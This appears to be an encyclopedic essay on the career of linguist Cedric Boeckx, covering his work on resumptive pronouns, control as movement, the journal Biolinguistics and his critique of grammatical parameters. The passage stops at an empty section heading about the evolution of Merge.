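# Cedric Boeckx: a linguist's career from syntax to the biology of language

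## Training in Belgium and Connecticut, and the thesis on chains, 1995 to 2003

Cedric Boeckx is a Belgian-trained linguist who made his name in syntax, the study of how words combine into sentences, and then moved into the biology and evolution of language. Since 2009 he has held a research professorship in Barcelona from ICREA, a Catalan institution that funds permanent posts at host universities. His fields now range from syntactic theory to neurogenomics, according to his Academia Europaea membership page, *Cedric Boeckx* (2023). The Europe-wide academy elected him that year.

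### The ideas he started from

Boeckx trained in generative grammar, the study, begun by Noam Chomsky, of the mental rules that let a speaker build and understand unlimited sentences. English speakers easily understand "My dentist's goat dislikes the trombone", though probably nobody has ever said it. Generative linguists attribute this ability to a language faculty, the biological capacity that lets humans acquire and use language. Universal grammar is the part of linguistic knowledge that they consider innate. In the version current when Boeckx was a student (he came to doubt it in Barcelona), universal grammar combined fixed principles with parameters, innate choice points whose settings make languages differ. For example, a child who hears "read the book" settles on putting verbs before their objects, as English does, while a child learning Japanese settles on putting them after.

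Minimalism, Chomsky's research programme since the 1990s, tries to explain grammar with as few special mechanisms as possible. Boeckx's doctoral thesis, *Mechanisms of Chain Formation* (2001), describes a good example of this simplification. In "There are two men in the garden", the verb is plural because of "two men", even though "there" is in the subject's usual place. In 1986 Chomsky proposed that the later phrase replaces "there" at a level of structure that is not pronounced. This wrongly predicts that sentences with "there" can have the same meanings as sentences where the phrase is the subject. "Someone from New York is likely to win the lottery" can be about one particular New Yorker, but "There is likely to be someone here" cannot be about one particular person. By 1995 Chomsky proposed that only the phrase's grammatical features move, and by 2000 that nothing moves and the verb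 agrees with the phrase at a distance. Linguists call this relation Agree, and it is central to the thesis.

Merge joins two linguistic units into a larger one and can apply again to its own output. It joins "the" and "book", then joins "read" to "the book". In movement, listeners hear a phrase in one position and interpret it in another. In "What did you buy?", the word "what" comes first, but listeners interpret it after "buy", as the thing bought. Those two positions form a chain, which is the set of positions that a moved phrase occupies in a sentence.

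Chains can be very long, but a phrase cannot normally move out of certain parts of a sentence, called islands. A clause beginning with "after" is an island. "John arrived after Bill kissed Sue" is acceptable, but "Who did John arrive after Bill kissed?" is not, even though its intended meaning is clear.

### Namur, Louvain and Storrs

Boeckx finished his candidature, the first stage of a Belgian degree, at Namur in 1995 and his licence at Louvain in 1997, both summa cum laude. His curriculum vitae (Boeckx 2022) also lists a Swiss federal scholarship for 1997 that he turned down. He went instead to the University of Connecticut at Storrs, where he took an MA in 2000 and a PhD in 2001. Željko Bošković supervised the thesis, and Howard Lasnik, Juan Uriagereka and William Snyder sat on the committee.

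The department had taken up minimalism early. Doctoral theses at the University of Connecticut included Daiko Takahashi's *Minimality of Movement* (1994), Bošković's *Principles of Economy in Nonfinite Complementation* (1995) and Roger Martin's *Minimalist Theory of PRO and Control* (1996). Lasnik had written with Chomsky on why movement goes in short steps, and Boeckx built his account of those steps on Takahashi's. Mona Anderson and David Michaels, one of his teachers, drove Boeckx to MIT on Thursdays, and he wrote that the conversations in the car mattered far more than any class he took.

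Boeckx traced the subject of his thesis to talks with Norbert Hornstein during a week at the University of Maryland in April 1999, and to a summer course that Joseph Aoun taught three months later. In the autumn of 2000 he was working on a bigger project, until Bošković advised him to put it aside and write "a more disciplined thesis". From Lasnik he learned to respect the work of John Robert Ross, whose 1967 dissertation had made islands a topic of study in linguistics.

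### A pronoun left behind

A resumptive pronoun fills the place where a moved phrase would otherwise leave a gap. "The book that I read it" sounds wrong in English, but Hebrew speakers can say either "the man that I saw" or, word for word, "the man that I saw him". Irish also allows both. McCloskey's *Resumption*, a survey of the field, gives two Irish versions of "the girl who the fairies stole away", one with a gap and one with "her".

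Boeckx rejected two accounts of the version with the pronoun. Many linguists thought that nothing moves in it, and that the speaker starts with an ordinary pronoun and links it to the phrase at the front, much as "she" links to "Sally" in "Sally said that she would resign". Others held that the phrase does move, and that the pronoun is a reduced pronunciation of the copy the phrase leaves behind.

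He argued against the first account with a Hebrew test that other linguists had devised. In "I informed the idiot that the teacher will flunk him", "the idiot" and "him" can refer to the same person. In a relative clause with a gap, such as "This is the guy that I informed the idiot that the teacher will flunk", the guy and the idiot have to be two people. If a resumptive pronoun were just a pronoun, putting "him" in the gap should make the single-person reading possible again, but in Hebrew it doesn't. The pronoun behaves like a gap, which suggests that something has moved away from it. He argued against the second account by pointing out that Hebrew also allows a phrase like "the idiot" in place of the resumptive pronoun. Such a phrase is hardly a cut-down copy of "the guy", since it adds an insult.

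His own proposal was that the pronoun and its antecedent (the phrase it refers back to) begin as one unit, and that movement splits them. It relies on an idea of Paul Postal's from 1966, that "the" and "it" are at bottom the same element: speakers pronounce it as an article when a noun follows and as a pronoun when nothing does. "The book that I read it" then comes about like this:

1. Merge joins the abstract article to "book".
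2. Merge joins that unit to "read", and further applications build "that I read [article + book]".
3. "Book" moves to the front of the clause by itself and leaves the article behind.
4. With no noun after it, the stranded article comes out as "it". A second article joins at the top, which gives "the book that I read it".

English has a pattern that looks similar. "The students have all left" means the same as "All the students have left". Dominique Sportiche explained this in 1988 by saying that "all the students" starts out as a unit next to "left", and "the students" then moves forward, leaving "all" behind. McCloskey later found the same pattern in West Ulster English questions, such as "What did you get all for Christmas?" His finding was useful to Boeckx because relative clauses involve the same kind of movement as questions, and some linguists had built theories to prevent that kind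 of movement from leaving anything behind.

The comparison is loose, so "all" helps illustrate the proposal but can't prove much. Later in the same chapter, Boeckx followed Bošković in denying that "all" and "the students" start together in quite the same way as his article and noun. He needed the difference because a stranded "all" can show agreement in some languages (Arabic was the disputed case), while his theory predicted no agreement for resumptive pronouns.

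Evidence from meaning better supports the idea that a resumptive pronoun is a stranded "the". In a "which" question, the hearer chooses from a set already under discussion, and semanticists had argued independently that "which" phrases contain a silent "the". If the idea is right, resumptive pronouns should appear with "which student" but not with plain "who". Hebrew speakers do accept "Which student did you meet him?" and reject "Who did you meet with him?" Lebanese Arabic allows the pronoun with "who" but not with "what", though "who" in that language can also refer to someone from a known set.

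Relative clauses show a related effect. The Hebrew for "the woman that every man invited thanked him" can be about one woman or a different woman for each man. With a resumptive "her" after "invited", the sentence can, out of context, only be about one woman. Neither of the older accounts explains why the pronoun narrows the meaning.

### How can movement cross an island?

Resumptive pronouns occur freely inside islands, and this was the main obstacle for Boeckx's analysis. Irish allows phrases that run, word for word, "the songs that it isn't known who composed them", where a gap in place of "them" would be impossible. If movement strands the pronoun, as Boeckx argued, the antecedent has moved out of an island, which should not be possible. The problem doesn't arise for linguists who think that nothing moves in these phrases, because islands restrict movement.

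His answer went back to Ross, who had held that movement as such has no limits and that islands block only certain kinds of rule. Boeckx kept this idea but held that what islands block is agreement. Chomsky had divided movement into three steps: two elements share a feature (Match), they agree in person, number and gender (Agree), and then one of them moves. Chomsky treated Agree as a precondition for moving, but Boeckx dropped that condition and let a phrase move based on Match alone.

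Boeckx's reasoning explains why "Who did John arrive after Bill kissed?" fails. Ordinary question movement includes an Agree step, and he knew of no language in which a verb agrees with something inside an "after" clause belonging to another verb. The same reasoning covers "Who did John meet the woman that said that Bill kissed?" It also covers the oddity of "Who did John grunt that Mary likes?", if "grunt" contains a hidden noun, as in "give a grunt that Mary likes someone". But an antecedent that leaves its pronoun behind can move without agreeing, so the island does not block it.

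Boeckx also had reasons to think that movement out of an island is possible in principle. Speakers reject "Which Marx brother did she say that a biography of is coming out?" but accept "A biography of one of the Marx brothers is coming out, but I don't know which." On Jason Merchant's analysis, the unspoken part of the second sentence contains the forbidden movement.

If the theory is right, resumptive pronouns should occur with words that don't agree, and they often do. Polish can introduce a relative clause with an invariable word like "that" or an inflected one like "who", and only the invariable word allows a resumptive pronoun. Irish changes the form of "that" depending on whether a gap or a pronoun follows, which Boeckx also took as a matter of agreement. Palauan, a Pacific language, is harder to explain. Its verbs carry special marking along the path of movement even when there is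 a resumptive pronoun, and the pronoun does not make movement out of an adverbial clause acceptable, which fits the theory. But the pronoun does make movement out of a relative clause acceptable, a difference Boeckx called puzzling. Albanian and Vata, a West African language, also seem to go against the prediction, because they use resumptive pronouns with relative words that seem to inflect.

Lasnik noticed a deeper gap in the account, which didn't explain why agreement can't reach into an adverbial clause. Boeckx replied in a footnote that he hadn't derived this from anything and that it "remains axiomatic". He thought his axiom better than the older ban on movement because it covered more facts, which is a fair defence. Still, part of the explanation of islands relied on a second fact that nobody had explained.

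John Benjamins published the book version in 2003 as *Islands and Chains: Resumption as Stranding*. Its five chapters follow the plan of the thesis, and the summary in LINGUIST List's *Books* (2003) gives the same solution, in which leaving the pronoun behind limits the role of agreement for the phrase that moves and so lets a chain form across an island.

### What other linguists made of it

Boeckx's curriculum vitae lists one review of *Islands and Chains* (2003), in the journal *English Linguistics* in 2007. Most of the argument over the book took place in other people's research. The publisher's page lists 177 publications that cite it, some as recent as 2025.

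The closest competing proposal came from Aoun, Lina Choueiri and Hornstein, who argued at about the same time that the antecedent and pronoun start as one unit, but only outside islands. Their evidence was Lebanese Arabic sentences like "Her bad student, we didn't tell any teacher that he cheated on the exam". "Her" can vary with "any teacher", so that each teacher has her own student, which suggests that the fronted phrase began lower in the sentence. This reading disappears when the pronoun "he" is inside an island, so they concluded that nothing has moved in those cases. The contrast is awkward for Boeckx, who wanted one analysis for every case.

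McCloskey considers both works centrally important in widening the role of movement, but he finds Boeckx's treatment of evidence like the Lebanese sentences "notably brief and tentative" and isn't sure such evidence settles anything. Later studies of Jordanian Arabic, French and Zurich German found the varying reading across island boundaries, which seems to support Boeckx. However, "his" also varies with "each student" in "The grade that each student receives is recorded in his file", where no plausible movement accounts for it.

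According to McCloskey, Boeckx's main argument for movement was the Hebrew "idiot" test. Opponents of the movement analysis can reply that the restriction could apply to any element whose nearest binder is at the front of the clause, however that element got there. Other facts support their view more directly. Irish speakers accept "the man that his wife left him", with "his" and "him" both meaning the man, while the English version with a gap is somewhat degraded. That difference would need explaining if both involved movement. In Swedish, resumptive pronouns behave just like gaps and make island violations worse. Boeckx had expected some variation of this kind and tied it to agreement. McCloskey draws the simpler conclusion that the term "resumptive pronoun" covers more than one thing, which seems safer on the evidence he collects.

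Two smaller claims have also been challenged. Boeckx compared resumption with clitic doubling, where a language such as Galician expresses an object twice ("we saw-him him"), and gave the two nearly the same structure. Hewett, in a University of Chicago dissertation, has since described several differences in how they behave. Boeckx also took the stray resumptive pronouns of English to occur only inside islands, but Blythe objects that corpus studies show otherwise. Blythe's objection has little effect on the theory, which was never about English. Boeckx had set those pronouns aside at the start because speakers still find such sentences faulty.

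### Illinois and Maryland

After his doctorate, Boeckx spent 2001–02 as a visiting assistant professor at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where students' ratings put him on the university's list of excellent teachers. He held the same rank in 2002–03 at Maryland, in the department where the conversations behind the thesis had begun. His colleague Hornstein shared half of his theory of resumption but had argued in print against extending it to islands. The two became regular co-authors, and their fullest collaboration was a later book with Jairo Nunes on control, the relation that makes "John" the understood subject of "leave" in "John wants to leave". The August 2003 announcement of *Islands and Chains* gave Boeckx's affiliation as Harvard.

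## Harvard, the books on minimalism and the journal Biolinguistics, 2003 to 2014

Boeckx taught linguistics at Harvard from 2003 to 2009, as assistant professor until 2007 and then as associate professor. Most of what he published there was still on syntax, but by 2005 his interests also included the origins of language and its neurobiological basis, according to his biography for *Advances in Minimalist Syntax*, a summer course he taught with Hornstein at MIT that year.

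Boeckx's curriculum vitae shows his work widening beyond syntax in 2005. That spring he taught a course called Biolinguistics at Harvard's Extension School, and in the autumn he taught it at the university proper. The same year he won a grant for a project on "the nature of linguistic computation" with the linguist Andrew Nevins and Marc Hauser, a psychologist who studied animal minds. In 2006 the provost funded a second project by the three of them and Albert Galaburda of Harvard Medical School. Boeckx, Hauser and Bridget Samuels, one of Boeckx's Harvard doctoral students, later wrote a chapter on looking for universal grammar in animals.

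In 2006 Harvard gave Boeckx its Roslyn Abramson Award for "excellence and sensitivity in teaching undergraduates". Four of the 16 undergraduate theses he supervised there won the university's Hoopes Prize.

### The case for minimalism

Boeckx wrote *A Course in Minimalist Syntax* (2005), a textbook on how to do minimalist analysis, with Lasnik and Uriagereka, who had both sat on his thesis committee. His *Linguistic Minimalism* (2006) explains the reasons for taking this approach. He called its first chapter "The Minimalist Gamble", after the bet that grammar comes close to the simplest system that could connect sounds with meanings.

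In his endorsement of the book, Chomsky highlights its argument that minimalism grew naturally out of earlier advances in understanding language and how children acquire it. He also highlights its argument that linguists should next separate the properties that only language has from the effects of more general principles, perhaps even laws of nature. Movement in short steps may be one such effect. If any efficient computation keeps its searches short, linguists need no special rule of grammar to explain the steps, and universal grammar can be smaller. Boeckx and Piattelli-Palmarini (2005) had discussed some of the same ideas a year earlier in *Language as a natural object*, drawing parallels with method in the natural sciences.

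Boeckx also insisted that minimalism is a programme and not yet a theory. Kertész (2010), in *Two Notions of ‘research program’ and the Historiography of Generative Linguistics*, reviewed the book alongside one by Pius ten Hacken, who considered minimalism a theory, the latest in a line going back to about 1960. The difference matters because evidence can refute a theory, but linguists can only judge a programme, which is a set of questions and a way of working, by what it leads them to find.

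Minimalism had harsh critics at the time. Kertész quotes Pieter Seuren, who called it "a sad example of spurious science", and cites others who attributed its success to Chomsky's authority. Boeckx's distinction is a reasonable answer to people who wanted finished results from a young programme, but a less satisfying one to Seuren, because it leaves unclear what would count as failure.

The book received reviews in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* and *Language*, and a nomination for a *Times Higher Education Supplement* award for young academic authors. Boeckx followed it with more technical work. In *Bare Syntax*, which his curriculum vitae dates to 2009 and other references to 2008, he tried to derive as much of sentence structure as possible from Merge. *Language in Cognition* (2009) is for beginners. Shelton noted in a review for LINGUIST List that it skips the usual survey of the subfields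 of linguistics and concentrates on language as part of biology and the mind.

### Is the silent subject a copy?

In a control sentence such as "Mary tried to leave", "Mary" is also the understood subject of "leave". On the standard account the subject of "leave" is a separate, silent pronoun, written PRO, that refers back to Mary. Hornstein proposed in 1999 that no such pronoun exists. Boeckx began defending the idea with him in 2003, and the two of them and Jairo Nunes set it out at length in *Control as Movement* (2010). On their account the sentence comes about like this:

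1. Merge joins "Mary" to "leave", which makes her the one who leaves.
2. Merge adds "to" and then "tried".
3. "Mary" moves up into the main clause and takes on a second role, as the one who tries.
4. Speakers pronounce the higher copy of "Mary" and leave the lower one silent.

Generative linguists already accepted a similar movement in "Mary seemed to leave", which they call raising. "Seem" gives its subject no role, so "Mary" gets its only role from "leave" and then moves up. For Boeckx and his co-authors, control differs from raising only in that the moved phrase takes on a second role, which older theories had not allowed.

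The proposal suits a minimalist because it removes a special element from the grammar. It would also explain why the subject is silent, since speakers normally leave lower copies unpronounced. If the silent subject is a copy, though, some languages might pronounce that copy instead of the higher one. Maria Polinsky and Eric Potsdam had described sentences of this kind in Tsez, a language of the Caucasus, and in Malagasy. Critics replied that only two verbs in Tsez behave this way, and that both may really be raising verbs.

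Bobaljik and Landau (2009) made the most serious objection in *Icelandic Control Is Not A-Movement*. (A-movement is the kind of movement found in raising.) They based it on case, the marking that distinguishes "he" from "him" in English. Icelandic subjects are usually nominative, like "he", but some verbs require a different case, which linguists call quirky case. The verb for "rescue" requires the dative, so Icelandic speakers say, word for word, "Him was rescued from the mountain."

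A noun phrase keeps its quirky case under raising. In the Icelandic for "The boys are believed to have been rescued", "the boys" stays dative even though it is now the subject of "are believed". In the Icelandic for "He hopes to be rescued from the mountain", however, speakers accept only the nominative "he". If "he" had started out next to "rescued" and moved, it should have kept the dative. The standard account can explain the nominative, because the dative goes to a silent pronoun and "he" was never near the verb that assigns it.

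Landau first made this point in 2003. Boeckx and Hornstein replied in 2006 that when a phrase receives two cases, the higher one overwrites the lower. Bobaljik and Landau answered that "the boys" should then lose the dative in raising as well, which doesn't happen. They also complained, with some justification, that the 2006 article had left out the examples the argument was based on.

Bobaljik and Landau's second objection concerned the Icelandic for "I asked Maria to be taken by the police", in which "Maria" is accusative, like "him", but "taken" is nominative. Boeckx and Hornstein had called this nominative a default, a form that appears when nothing else assigns a case. Bobaljik and Landau pointed out that "taken" is also feminine and singular, so it must be agreeing with something. They concluded that the silent subject has ordinary nominative case, like the subject of any full clause.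 That undermines the explanation of why it is silent, because if the lower clause can supply nominative case, speakers should be able to use a spoken subject there, as in "Jon hopes Eric to be hired". Icelandic speakers reject this too.

Boeckx, Hornstein and Nunes (2010), in *Icelandic Control Really Is A-Movement*, replied that they had never said control was raising, only that both involve movement. They traced the Icelandic contrast to the second role. Quirky case always comes with a particular role, so they proposed that a phrase loses its quirky case when it takes on another role. "He" gets the dative from "rescued", then moves up and takes on the role of the one who hopes. It therefore loses the dative and gets the nominative as an ordinary subject. "The boys" keeps its dative because "believed" assigns it no new role.

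The same reasoning explains "Her longs not to be cold", which has two quirky verbs. "Cold" assigns the dative and "long" the accusative, and the pronoun appears in the accusative, the last case it received. The reasoning also explains "Jon hopes not to be bored alone", where "Jon" is nominative but "alone" is dative. On their account, "alone" agreed with "Jon" while "Jon" still had the dative from "bored", and it kept that form after "Jon" moved. A silent dative pronoun would explain "alone" equally well, so this example doesn't show which theory is right.

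On the second objection, they denied that a word with default case must also have default gender and number. They also gave a different reason why the lower clause cannot have a spoken subject. A noun phrase must agree with a fully inflected verb, and an infinitive isn't one, so the phrase has to move out of the lower clause. This explanation fits the fact that Icelandic speakers also reject "It seems me to lack money", where the spoken subject of a raising verb's lower clause stays in that clause.

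The best new evidence in the reply dated from 1979, when Höskuldur Thráinsson asked 17 Icelandic speakers to judge the Icelandic for "I hope not to lack material for the thesis", where "lack" takes a quirky subject. Three found it perfect, nine found it somewhat questionable and five called it bad. Thráinsson suspected that verbs like "hope" need the subject of the embedded clause to be someone who acts, and a person who lacks material doesn't act. Boeckx and colleagues pointed out that the English sentence has the same roles and sounds fine. They took the speakers' unease as a sign that quirky case and a second role don't go together easily, as their proposal would suggest.

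Still, they conceded that the rule about losing quirky case, which they had added to deal with Icelandic, "does not follow from" the movement theory. The reply therefore shows that the theory can be made compatible with the Icelandic facts, but not that the facts support it, which is what they had claimed. The standard account explains the contrast without an extra rule, though it has to assume a pronoun that is always silent, and Boeckx and his co-authors were right that this needs explaining too.

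The argument has continued. The blog post *Stranding Quirky Case* (2022) discusses the same Icelandic contrast and says it is straightforward to explain on the standard theory. Fischer (2018) finds the movement theory attractive because it makes the link between "Mary" and the silent subject as close as a grammatical link can be. But Fischer finds that its current form conflicts with phase theory, which holds that grammar builds sentences in chunks and closes off most of each chunk once it is complete.

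### What counts as biolinguistics

The control debate was for specialists in syntax, but around 2006 Boeckx began planning a journal for the broader questions in his Harvard course. He later recalled, in *Boeckx stepping down as co-editor of Biolinguistics journal*, that linguists were returning to biological questions but had no obvious place to publish interdisciplinary work. Hornstein advised him to review papers faster than other linguistics journals did and to seek out contributors. Samuel Jay Keyser, the editor of *Linguistic Inquiry*, told him to decide at the start what would make him stop. Keyser's own rule was to quit if his journal began to lose money. Boeckx planned to charge nobody, so he decided instead to leave when the journal was no longer among the first places he recommended to his students.

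His co-editor was Kleanthes Grohmann of the University of Cyprus, with whom he had already edited a book on questions. Grohmann (2007) announced the launch on 6 December 2007 in *First Volume of Biolinguistics*. The volume had four articles, on philosophy, phonology, acquisition and syntax, along with shorter pieces and an interview.

The journal *Biolinguistics* opened with a statement of aims by its editors, *The Biolinguistics Manifesto* (Boeckx and Grohmann, 2007). Biolinguistics is the study of the biological foundations of the human capacity for language, and the editors organised it around five questions that Chomsky had posed: what people know when they know a language, how they acquire that knowledge, how they use it, how the brain implements it, and how it emerged in the species. They compared these with the questions that Nikolaas Tinbergen had set for the study of animal behaviour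 in 1963.

They then distinguished a weak and a strong sense of the word. In the weak sense, biolinguistics is "business as usual" for linguists trying to discover the properties of grammar. In the strong sense, it covers questions that linguists can't answer without evolutionary biology, genetics, neurology or psychology. Boeckx's thesis on resumptive pronouns fits the weak sense, while a study of which genes affect the growth of brain areas used in speech would fit the strong one. The editors' model for the strong sense was Eric Lenneberg's *Biological Foundations of Language* (1967). They added that they did not consider work in the weak sense inferior, and that it had often provided the basis for work in the strong sense.

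The word "biolinguistics" was already in use in 1950, when Clarence Meader and John Muyskens published a *Handbook of Biolinguistics*. In the 1970s Lyle Jenkins tried to start a journal called *Biolinguistics*, with letters of support from leading biologists. Boeckx and Grohmann credited minimalism with the revival of biolinguistics. A linguist who asks how well grammar meets the demands of the rest of the mind soon has to ask which parts of grammar are special to language, how they develop in a child and how they evolved. But Boeckx and Grohmann said that biolinguistics doesn't depend on minimalism, since Lenneberg had studied the biology of language without it.

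The weak sense is so wide that almost any generative linguist qualifies without learning any biology, and Hornstein was happy with that. Grohmann (2015), in *Biolinguistics for Biolinguistics*, reprinted a blog comment in which Hornstein argued that the language faculty is a biological entity, so linguists who study it are doing biolinguistics "even when we don't know a damn thing about genes". Hornstein called this the broad sense and kept "narrow" for work on brains and genes, which correspond to the manifesto's weak and strong senses. Grohmann himself had come to think the original distinction "perhaps unfortunate". Hornstein's terms are clearer about scope, but they don't settle whether work in the broad sense gives biologists anything they can use.

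### Critics, access and money

The first challenge to the definition appeared in the journal in 2008, when Robert Ladd, Dan Dediu and Anna Kinsella questioned its division into weak and strong senses. In *A Brief Note on the Scope of Biolinguistics*, Boeckx and Grohmann (2008) invited readers to respond at any length, from a page to a full paper, and called bridging the gap between the two senses their "ultimate goal".

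A year later, Boeckx and Grohmann went further and offered Paul Postal space to answer John Collins, who had written about his views. Boeckx had used Postal's old idea about "the" and "it" in his thesis, but Postal had since become one of Chomsky's fiercest opponents. He held that languages are abstract objects, like numbers, and so not part of biology, a view at odds with the journal's name. In *A Brief Note on the Scope of Biolinguistics*, Boeckx and Grohmann (2009) explained that the offer had been their own initiative, and remarked that Postal had used the space "amply". They wrote that they did not endorse everything they published, but wanted as many voices as possible.

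The journal was free to read, but at first readers had to register. In a blog post about the launch, titled *Biolinguistics*, Kai von Fintel put a question mark after "open access" because the website mentioned delayed access and authors had to sign over their copyright. According to a reply on the journal's behalf, the editors had little experience of online publishing and had chosen registration because it was easy and would show how many readers they had. They hoped to move to full open access and a Creative Commons licence. The journal now uses such a licence, which lets anyone reuse its articles, including the manifesto, if they give credit.

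The editors had some money from the Department of English Studies at the University of Cyprus but no publisher. They and a group of volunteers marked up the submissions and made the proofs.

### Stepping down

Boeckx resigned as co-editor of *Biolinguistics* on 31 March 2014, five years after leaving Harvard for his ICREA post in Barcelona. He resigned mostly because the field had changed. More journals now accepted work on the biology of language, and linguists had begun to write for them. Researchers could also post papers for free on servers such as bioRxiv, which biologists use to share work before a journal accepts it. He thought *Biolinguistics* needed new ideas, a different editorial board and perhaps another way of publishing, and that an editor who stayed too long could get in the way.

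Boeckx recalled the test he had set himself in 2006 but did not say whether the journal had failed it. His praise for the alternatives suggests it may have. He ended by asking readers to promote biolinguistics "in the strongest sense of the term", the kind he was mostly doing himself by then.

Grohmann carried on alone, and by the middle of 2015 he was worried. His editorial that June was the first item the journal had published all year, because too few people were sending it papers. He pleaded for submissions three times in seven pages. Five articles had each passed 7,000 views or downloads, and the most popular had about 18,000, but the journal had no official citation score to attract authors. The organisation that awards the best-known score had turned the journal down, partly because it had published too many conference papers, although Grohmann had sent those through the same review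 as everything else.

The journal survived and in 2022 joined PsychOpen GOLD, an open-access platform, so it now has a publisher. According to PsychOpen's *Biolinguistics* page, Grohmann is still editor-in-chief, articles come out continuously instead of in issues, and the journal's impact factor for 2024 was 1.7.

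## Barcelona and the turn to genetics and evolution, 2009 to 2021

Boeckx took up a tenured ICREA professorship in 2009. ICREA has no campus of its own, so he was based at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona until 2011 and has been at the University of Barcelona since 2012.

Boeckx was still learning biology when he arrived in Barcelona. In 2011, ten years after his doctorate, he went to a summer school in Venice on evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how changes in embryo growth lead to new forms. His books were slower to turn to biology. *Syntactic Islands* (2012) returned to the topic of his thesis, and the same year he won the Joan Solà prize for work with T. Martin on Catalan. By 2016, however, one of the aims listed on his ICREA profile was to "force a rethinking of long-held assumptions in theoretical linguistics".

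### Old parts in a new combination

Boeckx explained much of this rethinking in a two-hour interview at the University of Porto in November 2011. He described an early failure at Harvard, where he and Hauser had tried to restate the properties of grammar in terms that an experimenter could test in other species. They couldn't do it for a single property. The obstacle was features, the labels that linguists attach to words, such as "accusative" for "him". A biologist has no way to look for an accusative in a bird. Boeckx thought that if linguistics was part of biology, biologists had to be able to follow it.

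In 2002, Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch had published the best-known plan for comparing humans with other species. They divided the language faculty in two. The broad faculty includes everything that language draws on, such as memory and hearing, much of which other animals share. The narrow faculty includes only what is unique to both humans and language. They suggested that it might be only recursion, the ability to apply an operation to its own output, as Merge does.

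Boeckx liked the broad half, because it encouraged researchers to look for parts of language in other species. He thought the narrow half was badly defined. Many biologists hold that evolution makes new things by combining old parts in new ways. If language arose like that, each part belongs to the broad faculty, and only the combination is new. He compared language to water, which consists of hydrogen and oxygen but has properties that neither has alone. He thought linguists were asking a bad question when they asked whether case or agreement was "narrow" or "broad".

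This is a fair criticism of the definition, but an account of language also requires identifying the parts and explaining what brought them together. In 2011 Boeckx said only that different parts probably had different origins, so that no single explanation would cover the whole language faculty.

Boeckx (2015), in *Some thoughts on biolinguistics*, criticised linguists for a "naïve" biology in which genes directly encode universal grammar. His main example was FOXP2, a gene that researchers had identified in a family with an inherited language disorder. FOXP2 clearly matters for language, but it isn't a gene for grammar. People with a faulty copy also have other cognitive problems and trouble with movement, the gene has important roles outside the brain, and Neanderthals had the same coding sequence as modern humans. Boeckx didn't give up the idea that humans are born with a capacity for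 language. In a 2013 reply to the linguist Ray Jackendoff, he wrote that the genome is only one of several possible sources of innate ideas, and that he was more drawn to how the human brain develops early in life.

### The case against parameters

The universal grammar of Boeckx's student days included parameters, a list of innate choice points that was supposed to cover the ways grammars can differ. If genes don't specify a grammar, they are unlikely to contain such a list.

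There was a good reason to propose parameters, and Boeckx helped to publish a clear statement of it in *The Cambridge Handbook of Biolinguistics* (2013), which he edited with Grohmann. In *Introducing the volume*, they wrote that they had theoretical preferences but did not want to be dogmatic about them. In the next chapter, Lyle Jenkins explained that parameters were meant to solve a puzzle, which is that languages seem to vary without limit, yet children learn any of them quickly. If children are born with fixed principles and a set of switches, they only have to work out the position of each switch. A small change at one point in an intricate system can also have large effects, which would explain why languages look so different.

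At Porto, Boeckx agreed that biology limits how much languages can vary, but he said of parameters in the traditional sense, "as such I don't think that they exist." Linguists had proposed so many parameters that they hardly limited variation, since thirty independent yes-or-no parameters already allow more than a billion grammars.

Linguists had originally hoped that each parameter would explain a whole cluster of differences between languages, but the differences repeatedly turned out not to occur together. Even a single difference could be too varied for a parameter with two settings. Spanish speakers can leave out a subject pronoun, English speakers usually can't, and Hebrew and Finnish speakers can only in some contexts. One way to save the idea was to arrange parameters in a hierarchy, so that the setting of one determines which others a child has to consider.

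Boeckx and Leivada (2013), in *Entangled Parametric Hierarchies*, tested the most detailed hierarchy available. Giuseppe Longobardi and Cristina Guardiano had described 63 yes-or-no parameters for noun phrases, covering matters such as definiteness and the position of adjectives, in 23 living and five ancient languages. Boeckx and Leivada dropped one parameter because its stated conditions didn't match the data. Every child has to set 16 of the remaining 62. The other 46 are dependent, meaning they arise only if other parameters have certain settings.

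They traced the conditions for the dependent parameters back, step by step, to parameters that depend on nothing else. When a parameter had alternative routes, they wrote each route as a logical formula, and a Java program checked which routes each language satisfied.

A child would have had to set 20 dependent parameters to learn Latin, 30 to learn English, and 42 to learn Grico, a Greek variety of southern Italy. The route to one parameter has a single condition in Arabic but nine in Salentino, an Italian dialect. Another parameter has four routes in French and one in Basque. More than a third of the possible routes to that second parameter were not used in any language in the sample, and some routes to a different parameter were impossible because their conditions contradicted each other.

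Boeckx and Leivada argued that universal grammar can't be the same for everyone if the routes differ from language to language. This doesn't follow. A country can grant citizenship to anyone who was born there or has a parent who was, and the rule is the same for everybody even though some people qualify both ways. Their point about unused and impossible routes is stronger. A hierarchy was supposed to make the child's task easier, and an innate one with many routes that no language takes doesn't obviously help. They expected the problem to grow as linguists added more of the world's nearly 7,000 languages. But their sample was small and mostly Indo-European, so other languages might use some of the unused routes.

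Defenders of parameters have since changed the theory. *Formal Syntax and Deep History* (2020), by a team that included Longobardi and Guardiano, acknowledges the criticism that an innate list puts too heavy a burden on the child's mind. It replaces the list, which was the part Boeckx most objected to, with a few general schemata, or templates for possible grammatical relations. The yes-or-no choices arise when a child finds out whether a relation applies to a particular category in the language around them. This version avoids most of Boeckx and Leivada's objections and keeps what is most useful about parameters, a precise way to compare languages.

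Other linguists have kept hierarchies but made some of the parameters very small. *Inter- vs. Intra-Speaker Variation in Mixed Heritage Syntax* (2019) ranks them from macroparameters, which apply to every grammatical element of a type, down to nanoparameters, which can apply to a single word. A parameter for one word is hard to distinguish from a fact the child has learned about that word.

*Elementary Syntactic Structures* (2014) sets out Boeckx's alternative to parameters. Its subtitle is *Prospects of a Feature-Free Syntax*, and the book tries to do without the features that he and Hauser had failed to deal with. In standard minimalism, a word's features help determine what Merge can join it to. Boeckx lets Merge join units freely, and the systems for sound and meaning then sort out the results. On this account, syntax is the same in every speaker, and languages differ only in how people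 put its structures into words. Children learning English and Japanese both join "read" to "book", and each learns from other speakers which word to say first.

That leaves a universal grammar small enough for a biologist to investigate, and no obvious place in syntax for Match and Agree, the feature-sharing steps that had explained islands in his thesis. It also means that children must learn most of their grammar. Boeckx and Leivada had mentioned statistical models in which a learner forms general expectations from particular examples, as a child might come to expect verbs first after hearing a few verb phrases. But they didn't show that such a learner could acquire the 62 properties in their data, so the alternative was still much less developed than the theory they rejected.

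### Did Merge arise in one mutation?

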